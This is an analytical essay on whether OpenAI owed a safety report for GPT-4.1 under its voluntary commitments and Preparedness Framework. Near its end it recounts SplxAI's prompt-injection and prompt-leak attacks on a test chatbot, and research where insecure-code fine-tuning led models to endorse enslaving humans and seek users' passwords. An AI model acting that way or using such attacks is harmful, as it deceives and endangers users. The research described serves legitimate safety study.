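On OpenAI's reading, a company has to publish a report only when its new model is more capable than every other model in the industry. Google claimed this of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, so that model would be covered if the claim was right. GPT-4.5 would not be covered, because by OpenAI's own account it did worse than o1 on most of the Preparedness tests. GPT-4.1 would not be covered either. o3, released two days after GPT-4.1, would probably be covered if it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro overall. On this reading, a company that stayed slightly behind the leader could release models for years without having to publish a report on any of them.

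The word "overall" narrows the promise further. In spring 2025 different models led in different fields, so a company could argue that its model was ahead in coding but behind in science, and therefore not more powerful overall. If every company argued this way, the promise would cover no model. The clause also excludes a model that only equals the leader, because it requires the model to be more powerful. Nobody outside the company is responsible for deciding whether a model is covered.

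On this reading, the number of people who use a model also doesn't matter. This seems to be the reading's most serious drawback, because the companies justified commitment 6 by what users should know.

The fixed reading has drawbacks too. By 2025 many models were better than Claude 2 and PaLM 2, including small and cheap ones, and the number would keep growing. Only the word "significant" would keep companies from having to report on all of them. Reporting would be a nuisance for a model like GPT-4.1 nano, but hardly for a flagship product, and companies could limit the work by writing short reports.

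GPT-4 Turbo is harder for OpenAI to defend than GPT-4.1, because it apparently had no card of its own and came out only four months after the signing. If it was more powerful than GPT-4 and its rivals, the commitments covered it on either reading. OpenAI could answer that GPT-4 Turbo was a cheaper version of GPT-4 that accepted longer inputs, not a more powerful model. That is plausible, but it again leaves OpenAI to judge whether it has to write a report.

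### The version for later signatories

Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. They signed a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Its scope clause limits the model-specific promises to models more powerful than the "current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". Unlike the July text, the clause doesn't list any models or mention the industry. Commitment 6 is worded the same as in July.

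OpenAI had already signed the July version, so the September clause did not bind it. But the clause shows how a different standard would have applied to GPT-4.1.

GPT-4.1 falls outside the September clause whether it is compared with o1 or GPT-4.5, because it was not "overall more powerful" than either. It trailed o1, the obvious choice for comparison, on five of the eight tests in the earlier table, including science and mathematics. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its "largest and most knowledgeable model yet" that February, each scored higher on four tests. GPT-4.1 would fall within the clause only if "current" refers to September 2023, when OpenAI's most advanced model was GPT-4.

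| Text | If "current" means the signing date | If "current" means the release date |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 (signed by OpenAI) | In scope: more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan | Out of scope: weaker overall than o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| September 2023 (later signatories) | In scope: more powerful than GPT-4 | Out of scope: weaker than o1, roughly level with GPT-4.5 |

The September standard would make no difference to GPT-4.1, but it works better for the industry as a whole because every company would have to report whenever it surpassed its own best model, even if a rival was far ahead. That suits signatories like Adobe and Salesforce, which were unlikely to release the world's most powerful general model and would otherwise have promised almost nothing under commitment 6. The standard would also have applied to o3, regardless of how it compared with Gemini.

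Heidecke's defence of GPT-4.1 in May 2025 was closer to the September clause than to the one OpenAI signed, because he compared the model with o3, another OpenAI product, rather than with the rest of the industry.

### Were the commitments still in effect?

The companies wrote that they intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". They did not say whose regulations would count or who would decide whether the issues were substantially the same.

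In April 2025 no American law required a developer to publish a safety report, as Adler acknowledged when he criticised OpenAI, and the European Union's duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun to apply. The change of president had not ended the commitments either. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), point out that the Trump administration's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI left them in place. OpenAI did not suggest that they had expired. Its spokesperson would have had little reason to cite their scope clause if the company thought they no longer mattered. (Laws passed since then may have changed the position.)

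### Who accused OpenAI of a breach?

TechCrunch and CyberScoop both covered the missing card, and neither quoted anyone who accused OpenAI of breaking the White House commitments. TechCrunch compared the decision with what OpenAI had said before the summits in Britain and Paris. CyberScoop's article on GPT-4.1 quoted a post on X in which Adler said he would like OpenAI to be clearer about "having backed off this previous commitment", but he was referring to the promise in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to test fine-tuned versions of its models. Someone may have made the accusation on social media, but no named person seems to have made it in the press.

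Google did face that accusation, days before GPT-4.1 came out. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and that critics considered this a violation of its promises to the American government and at an international summit. Google had signed the same commitments as OpenAI in July 2023. As Fortune noted, it had also claimed that the new Gemini "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins", so it could hardly argue that the model was no more powerful than the current frontier.

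The two cases show that the commitments still had some force on the moving reading. Google's model was in scope on either reading, if one accepts Google's description of it, while OpenAI's was in scope only on the less natural one. The case that Google broke its word that April was therefore much stronger than the case against OpenAI.

### What OpenAI said before the summits

OpenAI's statements for international summits are harder to reconcile with the release of GPT-4.1 without a system card than the White House text is, because in one of them the company described its practice without limiting it to frontier models.

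The first was OpenAI's update on its voluntary commitments, published on 26 October 2023, before the AI Safety Summit in Britain. In this update, which also contains the "key part" remark about accountability, OpenAI (2023) said that it published system cards "for new AI systems that we deploy". On a plain reading, this covers GPT-4.1, which was a new AI system that OpenAI deployed.

As examples, OpenAI cited the cards it had published for GPT-4 and DALL-E 2 before the White House commitments, and two it had issued since. One came before the release of DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT, which OpenAI called its first major public release of a new model since signing, and the other covered GPT-4's ability to interpret images. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it evaluated "each new major model released for safety", including by red-teaming. If that was still true in April 2025, and if GPT-4.1 counted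 as a major model, then OpenAI had results it could have published.

However, OpenAI was describing its practice and did not promise to continue it. The following month it released GPT-4 Turbo, apparently without a separate system card, so the description, taken literally, was already too broad. Readers could reasonably have expected cards for important new models, but the statement is weak evidence that OpenAI was still obliged to publish them in 2025.

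OpenAI used narrower language on 7 February 2025, before the Paris summit. Its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* says that the company "regularly publishes system cards for new frontier AI systems". The British version of the sentence had not included "frontier", and "regularly" allows for exceptions. Amdo's explanation two months later is consistent with this wording, but OpenAI did not define a frontier system, so readers still could not have predicted which releases would get a card.

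The rest of the Paris passage gives critics more support. OpenAI said the cards contained safety evaluations, limitations, societal risks including fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, which is nearly the same wording as commitment 6. It then listed the cards it had released "since signing the voluntary commitments". The list starts with DALL-E 3, from 2023, so OpenAI must have meant the White House commitments and not those it made in Seoul the following year. The list also includes GPT-4's vision capabilities, GPT-4o, o1, the video generator Sora and the web-browsing agent Operator. OpenAI promised a card for deep research before it widened access to that tool.

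OpenAI was therefore presenting cards for a wide range of products as part of keeping its White House commitments. Several of these products are hard to describe as more powerful overall than anything else on the market. Operator, for instance, was more a new way to use a model than an advance in general ability. In the same document, OpenAI placed system cards alongside usage policies and abuse monitoring in a chapter it introduced as covering "non-frontier risks". A company can do more than it has promised, and OpenAI may have been listing every card that reflected well on it. But it is a little odd that OpenAI took credit for a broad practice in February, then defended an omission in April with the narrowest reading of the clause behind that practice.

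### The Seoul commitments

Between those two summits, in May 2024, OpenAI and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Wang and colleagues summarise the commitments' three aims as better risk management, more accountability and enough transparency for outsiders.

The Seoul text includes a duty to publish, but it is looser than commitment 6. The companies agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks, which OpenAI had already done with version 1 of the Preparedness Framework. They also agreed to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They affirmed in a separate list of good practices that they would publicly report a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. The text sets no timetable for these reports and does not list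 the test results they should include.

The Seoul commitments apply to frontier AI, which the signatories defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. This definition is slightly wider than the White House clause because it includes models that only match the leader. GPT-4.1 didn't match the leaders in general reasoning, so the Seoul commitments probably didn't require a report on it either. A critic could argue that "the most advanced models" means a broad group, not just the top one or two.

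### How OpenAI scored on the commitments

Wang and colleagues provide the most detailed assessment of whether companies kept their promises to the White House. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the commitments' wording, and scored 16 companies on each, including Apple, which had joined in July 2024. Two of the researchers scored every company independently and agreed in 75.6% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024.

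OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83.3%). Anthropic followed with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%, and Apple was last with 13.3%. The average was 53.3% (the abstract gives 54%). OpenAI could cite this ranking as independent evidence that it took the commitments more seriously than its competitors did.

OpenAI did less well on public reporting. Commitment 6 has seven of the 30 indicators, and OpenAI earned five of them, or 71%. Anthropic earned all seven, while Amazon, Google, IBM and Nvidia earned six each. The appendices to the full version, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), give the criteria and the reason for each score. The table below adds an estimate of what GPT-4.1 would have earned, based on its launch post and OpenAI's general usage policies.

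| Indicator | What the researchers required | OpenAI's score, based on o1 | Likely score for GPT-4.1 at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Public documentation of what the model can do | Yes | Yes |
| Limitations | Limitations specific to the model | No | No |
| Appropriate use | A statement of intended uses | No | No |
| Inappropriate use | A statement of prohibited uses | Yes | Yes |
| Safety evaluations | Tests for severe risks, such as weapons and child safety | Yes | No |
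| Societal risks | An account of effects such as bias | Yes | No |
| Adversarial testing | Published results, not just a description of methods | Yes | No |

The researchers applied some of these criteria strictly. Amazon lost the point for adversarial testing because it described its red-teaming without giving the results. Nvidia lost the point for safety evaluations because its results did not cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. OpenAI got no point for limitations. The o1 system card discusses several safety problems, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* does not count that discussion as a comprehensive description.

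The missing GPT-4.1 card could not have affected OpenAI's score. The evidence cutoff was more than three months before the release, and for model-specific indicators the researchers looked only at each company's flagship, which for OpenAI was o1. A company could publish one excellent card a year, release a dozen other models without any documentation, and lose no points on those indicators. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini before the cutoff, apparently without cards of their own, and lost no points for either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the commitments may also cover models other than the flagships.

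If the researchers had chosen GPT-4.1 as the flagship, OpenAI would have lost three points for public reporting and probably two more for red-teaming, since they based those on the o1 system card. Its total would have fallen from 25 to 20 out of 30, or 66.7%, the same as Amazon and Meta. This estimate is rough, and slightly unfair because OpenAI never presented GPT-4.1 as its flagship, but it shows that the company's first place depended heavily on the o1 system card.

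## What OpenAI's own testing rules required

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework matters more here than the White House text because OpenAI wrote it for its own releases. The debate over the missing card often treated testing a model and publishing the results as a single duty. Version 1 of the framework, in force at the launch, probably required OpenAI to test GPT-4.1 but did not require it to publish anything. In version 2, issued the day after the launch, OpenAI promised to publish some results, but it probably no longer had to test a model like GPT-4.1.

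### Which version applied

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the API on 14 April 2025. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework and the post announcing it, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), are both dated 15 April, so version 1 was still the published policy on launch day. That version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), is dated 18 December 2023. OpenAI called the release of o3 and o4-mini on 16 April its first launch under version 2.

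Some press coverage got the timing of the launch and the new policy wrong. CyberScoop described GPT-4.1 as the first model OpenAI had released since announcing changes to its safety testing, but the launch came before the announcement. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, wrote on 16 April that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 "yesterday", which would put the launch and the new policy on the same day.

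Some developers had used GPT-4.1 even earlier, when OpenAI tried out early versions under the code names Quasar Alpha and Optimus on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. In version 1, OpenAI defined deployment as the whole range of ways to release a technology "for external impact", so the trial probably counted as deployment too.

OpenAI must have been using version 2 before publishing it, because its Safety Advisory Group had judged o3 against the new thresholds by 16 April. The people who cleared GPT-4.1 may also have had the new rules in mind. But customers could not read those rules on 14 April, so version 1 is the fairer standard for the API launch. Version 2 applied by 14 May, when OpenAI brought the model to ChatGPT.

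The spokesperson who answered CyberScoop in late April cited version 2 and the scope clause in the White House commitments. Version 2 was OpenAI's policy by then, so citing it was natural, but the citation does not explain what OpenAI had to do before the launch.

### What version 1 required

In version 1, OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It promised to run its evaluations before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch "any non-trivial capability change". This included whenever there was a major algorithmic breakthrough or effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) more than doubled. Version 1 did not exempt models behind the frontier.

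Outsiders cannot check the compute trigger because OpenAI has not disclosed its training figures, but the broader rule about capability is easier to apply. GPT-4.1 scored more than 21 points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a gain that is hard to call trivial.

The coding gain is also relevant to autonomy, one of the four risks. Under version 1, a model reached medium risk for autonomy if, with basic supporting software, it could complete well-specified coding tasks in a small or purpose-built codebase. OpenAI had rated GPT-4.5 low for autonomy, and GPT-4.1 scored much higher on SWE-bench Verified. After a full evaluation, OpenAI might therefore have rated GPT-4.1 medium, which would still have allowed its release.

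In its defence, OpenAI could reasonably argue that version 1 called for a single, regularly updated Scorecard of the company's current level of risk, which a model weaker than those already tested would leave unchanged. This argument is strong for biology, given GPT-4.1's lower science scores. It is weaker for software, because GPT-4.1 had the highest SWE-bench Verified score in OpenAI's launch table, although OpenAI had by then evaluated the stronger o3 internally. But the argument depends on OpenAI already knowing that GPT-4.1 was weaker in the relevant ways, and version 1 called for evaluations to find that out.

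So version 1 probably required at least some tests of GPT-4.1. OpenAI may have followed the rule, since it said in May that it had tested the model before launch. But the launch post gave no Preparedness ratings, so readers could not tell whether those tests included the ones in version 1.

Version 1 required OpenAI to publish almost nothing. The Preparedness team was to send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leadership and its board. Employees could see reports and decisions, with some material removed, and independent auditors were to check the evaluations. OpenAI mentioned system cards only as one of its existing safety processes and did not promise to publish the Scorecard. It could therefore release GPT-4.1 without a system card and still comply with version 1.

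### What changed the next day

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is version 2, differs from version 1 on both duties.

| Question | Version 1 (in force on 14 April 2025) | Version 2 (from 15 April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| When must OpenAI test? | Whenever there is a non-trivial change in capability | When a deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a High or Critical threshold |
| Which risks does it track? | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; autonomy | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
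| Must it test versions fine-tuned for misuse? | Yes | Given only as an example, for models whose weights OpenAI will release |
| Is there a lighter rule for models derived from older ones? | No | Yes, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly |
| Must it publish results? | No | Yes, for "major deployments" |

OpenAI still tracked persuasion as a risk on 14 April but stopped the next day. It had rated GPT-4.5 medium for persuasion less than seven weeks before. In version 1, OpenAI worried that models could produce persuasive material at almost no cost, which was a sensible thing to check in GPT-4.1 because it was far cheaper than GPT-4.5. From 15 April, OpenAI dealt with persuasion through its usage policies and by investigating misuse. It argued that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm, which was the death or grave injury of thousands of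 people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn found this reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

Version 2 has stronger publication requirements than version 1, though critics mostly discussed what OpenAI had removed. For major deployments, OpenAI promised to publicly describe the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations in each tracked category and its reasons for deploying the model. It reserved the right to summarise or redact this information, and it did not set a deadline or define "major deployment". The ChatGPT release in May would be one in the ordinary sense of the term, since GPT-4.1 mini went to every user.

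However, OpenAI promised to publish only its "Preparedness Framework results". If a model falls outside the framework, OpenAI need not produce any results to publish. OpenAI therefore owed the public a report on GPT-4.1 only if version 2 required it to test the model.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-4.1

The requirements depend partly on where GPT-4.1 came from. In a footnote to version 2, OpenAI said that a model it distils or fine-tunes from one already found to be below High will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures". The footnote would seem to apply if GPT-4.1 was a fine-tuned GPT-4o.

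The best evidence is an interview with Pokrass and her colleague Josh McGrath on the podcast Latent Space, published on 15 April as *GPT 4.1: The New OpenAI Workhorse*. According to a machine-made transcript, a speaker who appears to be Pokrass said that GPT-4.1 nano and mini were both new "pre-trains" and that the larger model was "a new mid train". Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Mid-training continues training an existing model on more data. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and do particular kinds of tasks. The speaker said that a significant share of the gains had come from new post-training techniques.

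The summary of a later Pokrass interview on TubeGraph matches this account and describes the mid-train as a "freshness update". It also gives a rough timetable of three months studying GPT-4o's weaknesses, three months of training experiments and a month of user trials.

GPT-4.1 was therefore built from an existing model rather than trained from scratch, and no one has said it was simply a fine-tuned GPT-4o. Pokrass did not name the existing model, which may have been the one underlying GPT-4o. When the hosts asked whether GPT-4.1 had roughly the same architecture as GPT-4o, she gave no direct answer. When they asked about distillation from GPT-4.5, she replied that OpenAI was always using various research techniques, that distillation was especially useful for small models, and that some of what made GPT-4.5 good at following instructions had gone into GPT-4.1. This is consistent with Lambert's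 guess on launch day but does not confirm it.

The two smaller models had new pre-training, so they are not simple fine-tunes of GPT-4o mini, though OpenAI may still have distilled them from something larger. It is therefore unclear whether the footnote covers any of the three models. The footnote also makes an exception when there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. OpenAI announced "major gains in coding and instruction following" over GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so it would have trouble relying on the footnote if it started from those models.

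### The "plausible chance" test

The main rule in version 2, which the spokesperson cited to CyberScoop, is that the framework applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the corresponding risks. A Safeguards Report is an internal document on how OpenAI will keep a dangerous ability from causing severe harm.

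GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT was clearly a new deployment. It probably had no earlier Safeguards Report to rely on, because OpenAI wrote in version 2 that none of its models was yet capable enough to pose severe risks, even without safeguards. That leaves the chance of reaching a threshold. The lower of the two thresholds, High, has a separate definition for each category:

- **Biological and chemical:** the model gives a novice with basic technical training enough help to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
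- **Cybersecurity:** the model can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.
- **AI self-improvement:** the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024.

GPT-4.1 very probably met none of these. The stronger o3 was below High in all three, and the outside tests in its system card suggest that it was not close in cybersecurity. Pattern Labs, a security company, tested o3 on hacking challenges, and o3 solved 16 of the 19 easy ones, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. OpenAI reported that Pattern Labs concluded o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

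Several points would justify a quick check of GPT-4.1, though they don't make it likely that the model would have overtaken o3 in any of the three categories. "Plausible" is arguably a low bar, since OpenAI attached no probability to it. In the same document, OpenAI described itself as "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm, and it treated any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Customers could also fine-tune GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini from the first day, according to the Latent Space summary, and in version 2 OpenAI listed "enabling finetuning" among the changes that can bring an existing model under the framework.

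OpenAI also gave examples of deployments that the framework covers, and two of them complicate its case. One is "every frontier model" that it plans to release. Version 2 doesn't define a frontier model, so whether OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 could depend on how the company labeled it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of recent, powerful models.

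The other example is an incremental update or distilled model with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The word "unexpectedly" is odd because, read literally, it excludes large gains that OpenAI planned. GPT-4.1's coding gain was one of these. According to TubeGraph, the team deliberately gave coding data more weight in training and chat data less. OpenAI presumably meant that its forecasts would already have flagged any planned gain big enough to matter. But the footnote on derived models doesn't include this qualifier, so a company applying the rules could reach different answers depending on which passage it used.

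OpenAI was therefore probably right that version 2 did not require these tests, and readers can check much of its reasoning against the o3 card. But that conclusion covers only severe harms. The GPT-4.5 system card also had results on disallowed content, jailbreaks, bias and invented facts, none of which depended on the Preparedness Framework. Version 2 can explain why a GPT-4.1 card might have had no Preparedness chapter, but not why the other chapters were missing.

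Version 2 also weakens the argument that OpenAI releases models too often to test them all. In it, OpenAI said it was deploying better models "more often than ever" and gave this as a reason to develop automated evaluations that could keep up. Every model covered by the framework goes through these evaluations first, and experts do slower work only if the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence.

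### Who decides, and who finds out

If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final deployment decisions and can act without the group. A board committee can ask for information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. For models that seem clearly outside the framework, version 2 does not name anyone to make or check that judgement.

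OpenAI promised to keep internal records of its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary of test results. It did not promise to publish a finding that a model needs no testing. The public learned OpenAI's position on GPT-4.1 because reporters asked. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether the group considered the model.

Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined which actions version 2 demands, encourages, discourages or merely allows, and concluded that it guarantees no measures to reduce risk. That is a harsh conclusion about a document with fairly detailed rules for models at High and above, but it is close to literally true for a model that OpenAI places outside the framework, because none of the rules then apply. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that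 it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A short public notice each time OpenAI exempts a model would be easy to add.

### Adler's complaint about fine-tuned models

After version 2 came out, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models.

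The wording of version 1 supports him. In it, OpenAI promised to run its evaluations on base models and on "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards in place. To find out how much a model could help with a biological weapon, for example, testers would first train a copy to be as good as possible at the relevant biology. OpenAI wanted to know the worst case, and it reasoned that further training can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses.

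Version 2's description of the tests mentions fine-tuning only as an example of matching them to the access that attackers will have: "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". (A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it work, and anyone who has them can retrain it.) OpenAI still tests a version that rarely refuses dangerous questions, which may mean preparing a separate variant, but making a model refuse less is different from giving it extra training in virology.

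Adler was also right that OpenAI made the change quietly. In an appendix to Version 2, OpenAI lists 12 key changes but does not mention that it had narrowed the promise. In the closest item, it describes the new passage as "more detail" on how it draws out a model's capabilities. OpenAI does not appear to have answered Adler directly, and the passages its spokesperson sent to CyberScoop do not address his point.

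OpenAI's policy is easier to defend than its silence about it. Attackers who can reach a model only through OpenAI's servers cannot retrain it freely, so testing a specially trained copy may overstate the danger. This defence is weaker for GPT-4.1 because customers can fine-tune it through the API, although OpenAI has more control over training on its own machines than over weights it has released. Adler himself accepted that people could disagree about whether the tests were needed. He told his followers that he was "overall happy" to see the framework updated, and that removing a promise was better than keeping it and not following it.

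He had reason to suspect that OpenAI wasn't following it. In an earlier post, *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he praised OpenAI as the only company to have promised such tests, but found limited evidence in its public reports that it was running them. The change may therefore have brought the written policy closer to what OpenAI already did.

CyberScoop's article linked the complaint to GPT-4.1 misleadingly. It contrasted the model with OpenAI's "previous fine-tuned models" and described a distinction between testing frontier models and fine-tuned ones, which makes it sound as if Adler's point depended on GPT-4.1 being a fine-tuned GPT-4o. His earlier post shows that he meant copies trained specially for testing, which OpenAI could make from any model. Under version 1, OpenAI should have made such copies of GPT-4.1 if the model's gains called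 for a new evaluation. A day later it no longer had to, because it was not releasing the weights.

OpenAI did run tests of this kind when it prepared to release the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025. It fine-tuned the model for harmful purposes to see whether the model could reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and asked METR to review the method (METR, 2025). METR sent 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's guidelines limited these recommendations to changes the company could make within 14 business days.

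## What outside tests of GPT-4.1 found

Outside testers found weaknesses in GPT-4.1, though not always the ones that headlines suggested. In one test, a chatbot strayed from its task more often when it ran on GPT-4.1 than on GPT-4o. When researchers fine-tuned both models on insecure code, GPT-4.1 became harmful more readily. Anthropic found that both models would help simulated users with plainly dangerous requests. A typical system card would probably have reported how well GPT-4.1 resisted jailbreaks and followed developers' instructions. It would not have revealed the insecure-code result, because OpenAI's cards included no such test.

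### A finance chatbot on two models

The first detailed comparison, SplxAI's *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025), came out on 22 April, eight days after the launch. The company's researchers invented a chatbot for the wealthy clients of an imaginary investment firm. In the system message, they described the firm's products and listed what the chatbot must refuse, such as questions unrelated to finance, messages in other languages and requests to recommend a competitor. They also included a fake administrator login and payment token, with an order never to reveal them.

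The researchers then ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against the chatbot on each model. The scenarios fell into 11 categories: leaks of the instructions, data theft, phishing, manipulation, fake news, harmful content, profanity, forbidden links, competitors, off-topic requests and intentional misuse. SplxAI tried three sets of instructions to see what would happen when a business switched models.

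| Instructions | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written for GPT-4o and left unchanged | Both | GPT-4.1 failed "more than 2x" or 3 times as many tests |
| Lightly edited to follow OpenAI's advice for GPT-4.1 | Both | GPT-4.1 failed 3 times as many tests |
| Written from scratch for GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 only | GPT-4.1 rejected most attacks |

With the unchanged instructions, GPT-4.1 had "more than 2x" as many failures according to the post's list of key findings, but three times as many according to the main text. Both figures may approximate a number between two and three, but SplxAI did not reconcile them.

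With the lightly edited instructions, GPT-4o carried out about 9% of requests outside the chatbot's job, and GPT-4.1 carried out nearly 30%. In SplxAI's examples, GPT-4.1 wrote content, produced code, answered trivia and converted units, while GPT-4o refused. Most of these failures are more a nuisance than a danger. A simple count of failed tests gives a bank chatbot that wastes a little money converting miles to kilometres the same weight as one that reveals a payment token, which is a serious problem.

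SplxAI blamed the gap on how GPT-4.1 handles instructions. OpenAI wrote in its prompting guide that the model follows them "more closely and more literally than its predecessors". According to SplxAI, developers therefore have to tell GPT-4.1 about unwanted behavior that GPT-4o would infer, and nobody can list everything a chatbot should refuse. The explanation is plausible but doesn't quite fit the test, because GPT-4.1 often broke an explicit rule. The edited instructions told the chatbot to decline anything unrelated to its main task, and even gave a question about Formula 1 as an example.

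Besides rewording the instructions, the researchers dropped a separate rule on checking suspicious input and a section on particular threats. Both models received the same text, so the comparison between them is still valid. But the test cannot show that OpenAI's advice made GPT-4.1 less secure, because the omissions may have done so.

The instructions written from scratch worked much better. They set out the rules as a list, repeated them at the end and included sample refusals. They also confined the chatbot to a fixed description of the firm's products and forbade it to discuss financial advice, even though SplxAI described it as a financial advisor. SplxAI didn't try these instructions on GPT-4o or measure whether the chatbot still served its clients well, so the test shows only that GPT-4.1 can keep to its task when given carefully written instructions. Jurinčić told CyberScoop that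 his team had needed four to five hours to arrive at a version that worked. A business without security specialists would be more likely to reuse its old instructions.

SplxAI had a commercial interest in the result. It used its own products to strengthen the original instructions and run the attacks, and it concluded that businesses need continuous automated testing, which it sells. It published all three sets of instructions but withheld the full list of scenarios as its intellectual property, so nobody else can repeat the test exactly. The first set of instructions also favoured GPT-4o, because the researchers had designed it for that model. The test therefore reasonably shows what can happen when a business switches to GPT-4.1 without adapting its instructions, but it is weak evidence about which model is safer in general.

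OpenAI's usual cards included password and mathematics-tutor tests, which were close to this one. In its report on a later exchange of tests with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) described the password test as part of the standard set it runs and publishes. The same scores for GPT-4.1 would have given developers some idea of whether their instructions would hold when a user tried to get around them. They would not have shown that a finance chatbot was more likely to answer trivia, since a model could protect passwords well and still answer off-topic questions.

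### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after someone fine-tunes a model on a narrow task. Researchers described it in February 2025, after experiments with GPT-4o. They trained the model on examples in which a beginner asks for simple Python code and receives code with an undisclosed security hole. Then they asked it neutral questions unrelated to programming. Many of the answers were normal, but in others the model claimed that AIs should enslave humans, expressed admiration for Nazis or gave dangerous advice.

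Nine days after GPT-4.1 came out, in a talk titled *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) reported that it gave misaligned answers with "substantially higher probabilities" than GPT-4o. He called the results unpublished and gave no figures. According to AiNews' *Tests Suggest OpenAI’s GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o*, the results included problematic answers about gender roles and attempts to obtain a user's password. Without a rate, the password attempts show that the model could behave this way but not how often it did.

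In the February experiments, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when the researchers fine-tuned it on secure code instead of insecure code, so fine-tuning on code does not cause the effect by itself. Misalignment also almost vanished when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code and gave a good reason. The model had not simply lost its ability to refuse, since Evans said the version trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests, unlike a model deliberately trained to accept them.

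Evans's tentative explanation was that each training step can make insecure answers more likely by making the assistant slightly more malicious. A malicious assistant might often slip security holes into a beginner's code, while a well-behaved one rarely would. The model could in principle learn to be malicious only when writing code, but every training example shows bad behaviour, so nothing in the data pushes it to stay well behaved elsewhere.

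In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on the original secure and insecure code. They asked each version eight open questions, 30 times each, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

| Training | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| Secure code | 93.6 | 95.7 |
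| Insecure code | 41.9 | 67.7 |

GPT-4.1 lost 51 points after training on insecure code, roughly twice the drop of about 26 points in GPT-4o. The difference far exceeds the standard errors, which are below 3 points, but the test's eight questions are a small sample of what people ask. Costa and Vicente also trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models, and both then scored higher than GPT-4.1.

Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o scored almost exactly the same, as the top row of the table shows. The research found that GPT-4.1 was easier to misalign through fine-tuning, but it gives no sign that the unmodified model was worse. The AiNews headline, which calls GPT-4.1 less aligned than GPT-4o, is therefore misleading about the model that most customers used.

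In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary, helpful conversations, which is closer to how companies train models than using insecure code alone. They also trained models on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Training data | How the researchers asked the questions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
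|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90% insecure code | Plainly | Below 2.1% | Below 0.4% |
| 20% insecure code | With an instruction to answer as Python text | 31.2% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code | With an instruction to answer as Python text | 43.3% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | With a note about preparing a class | 7.1% | 0.3% |

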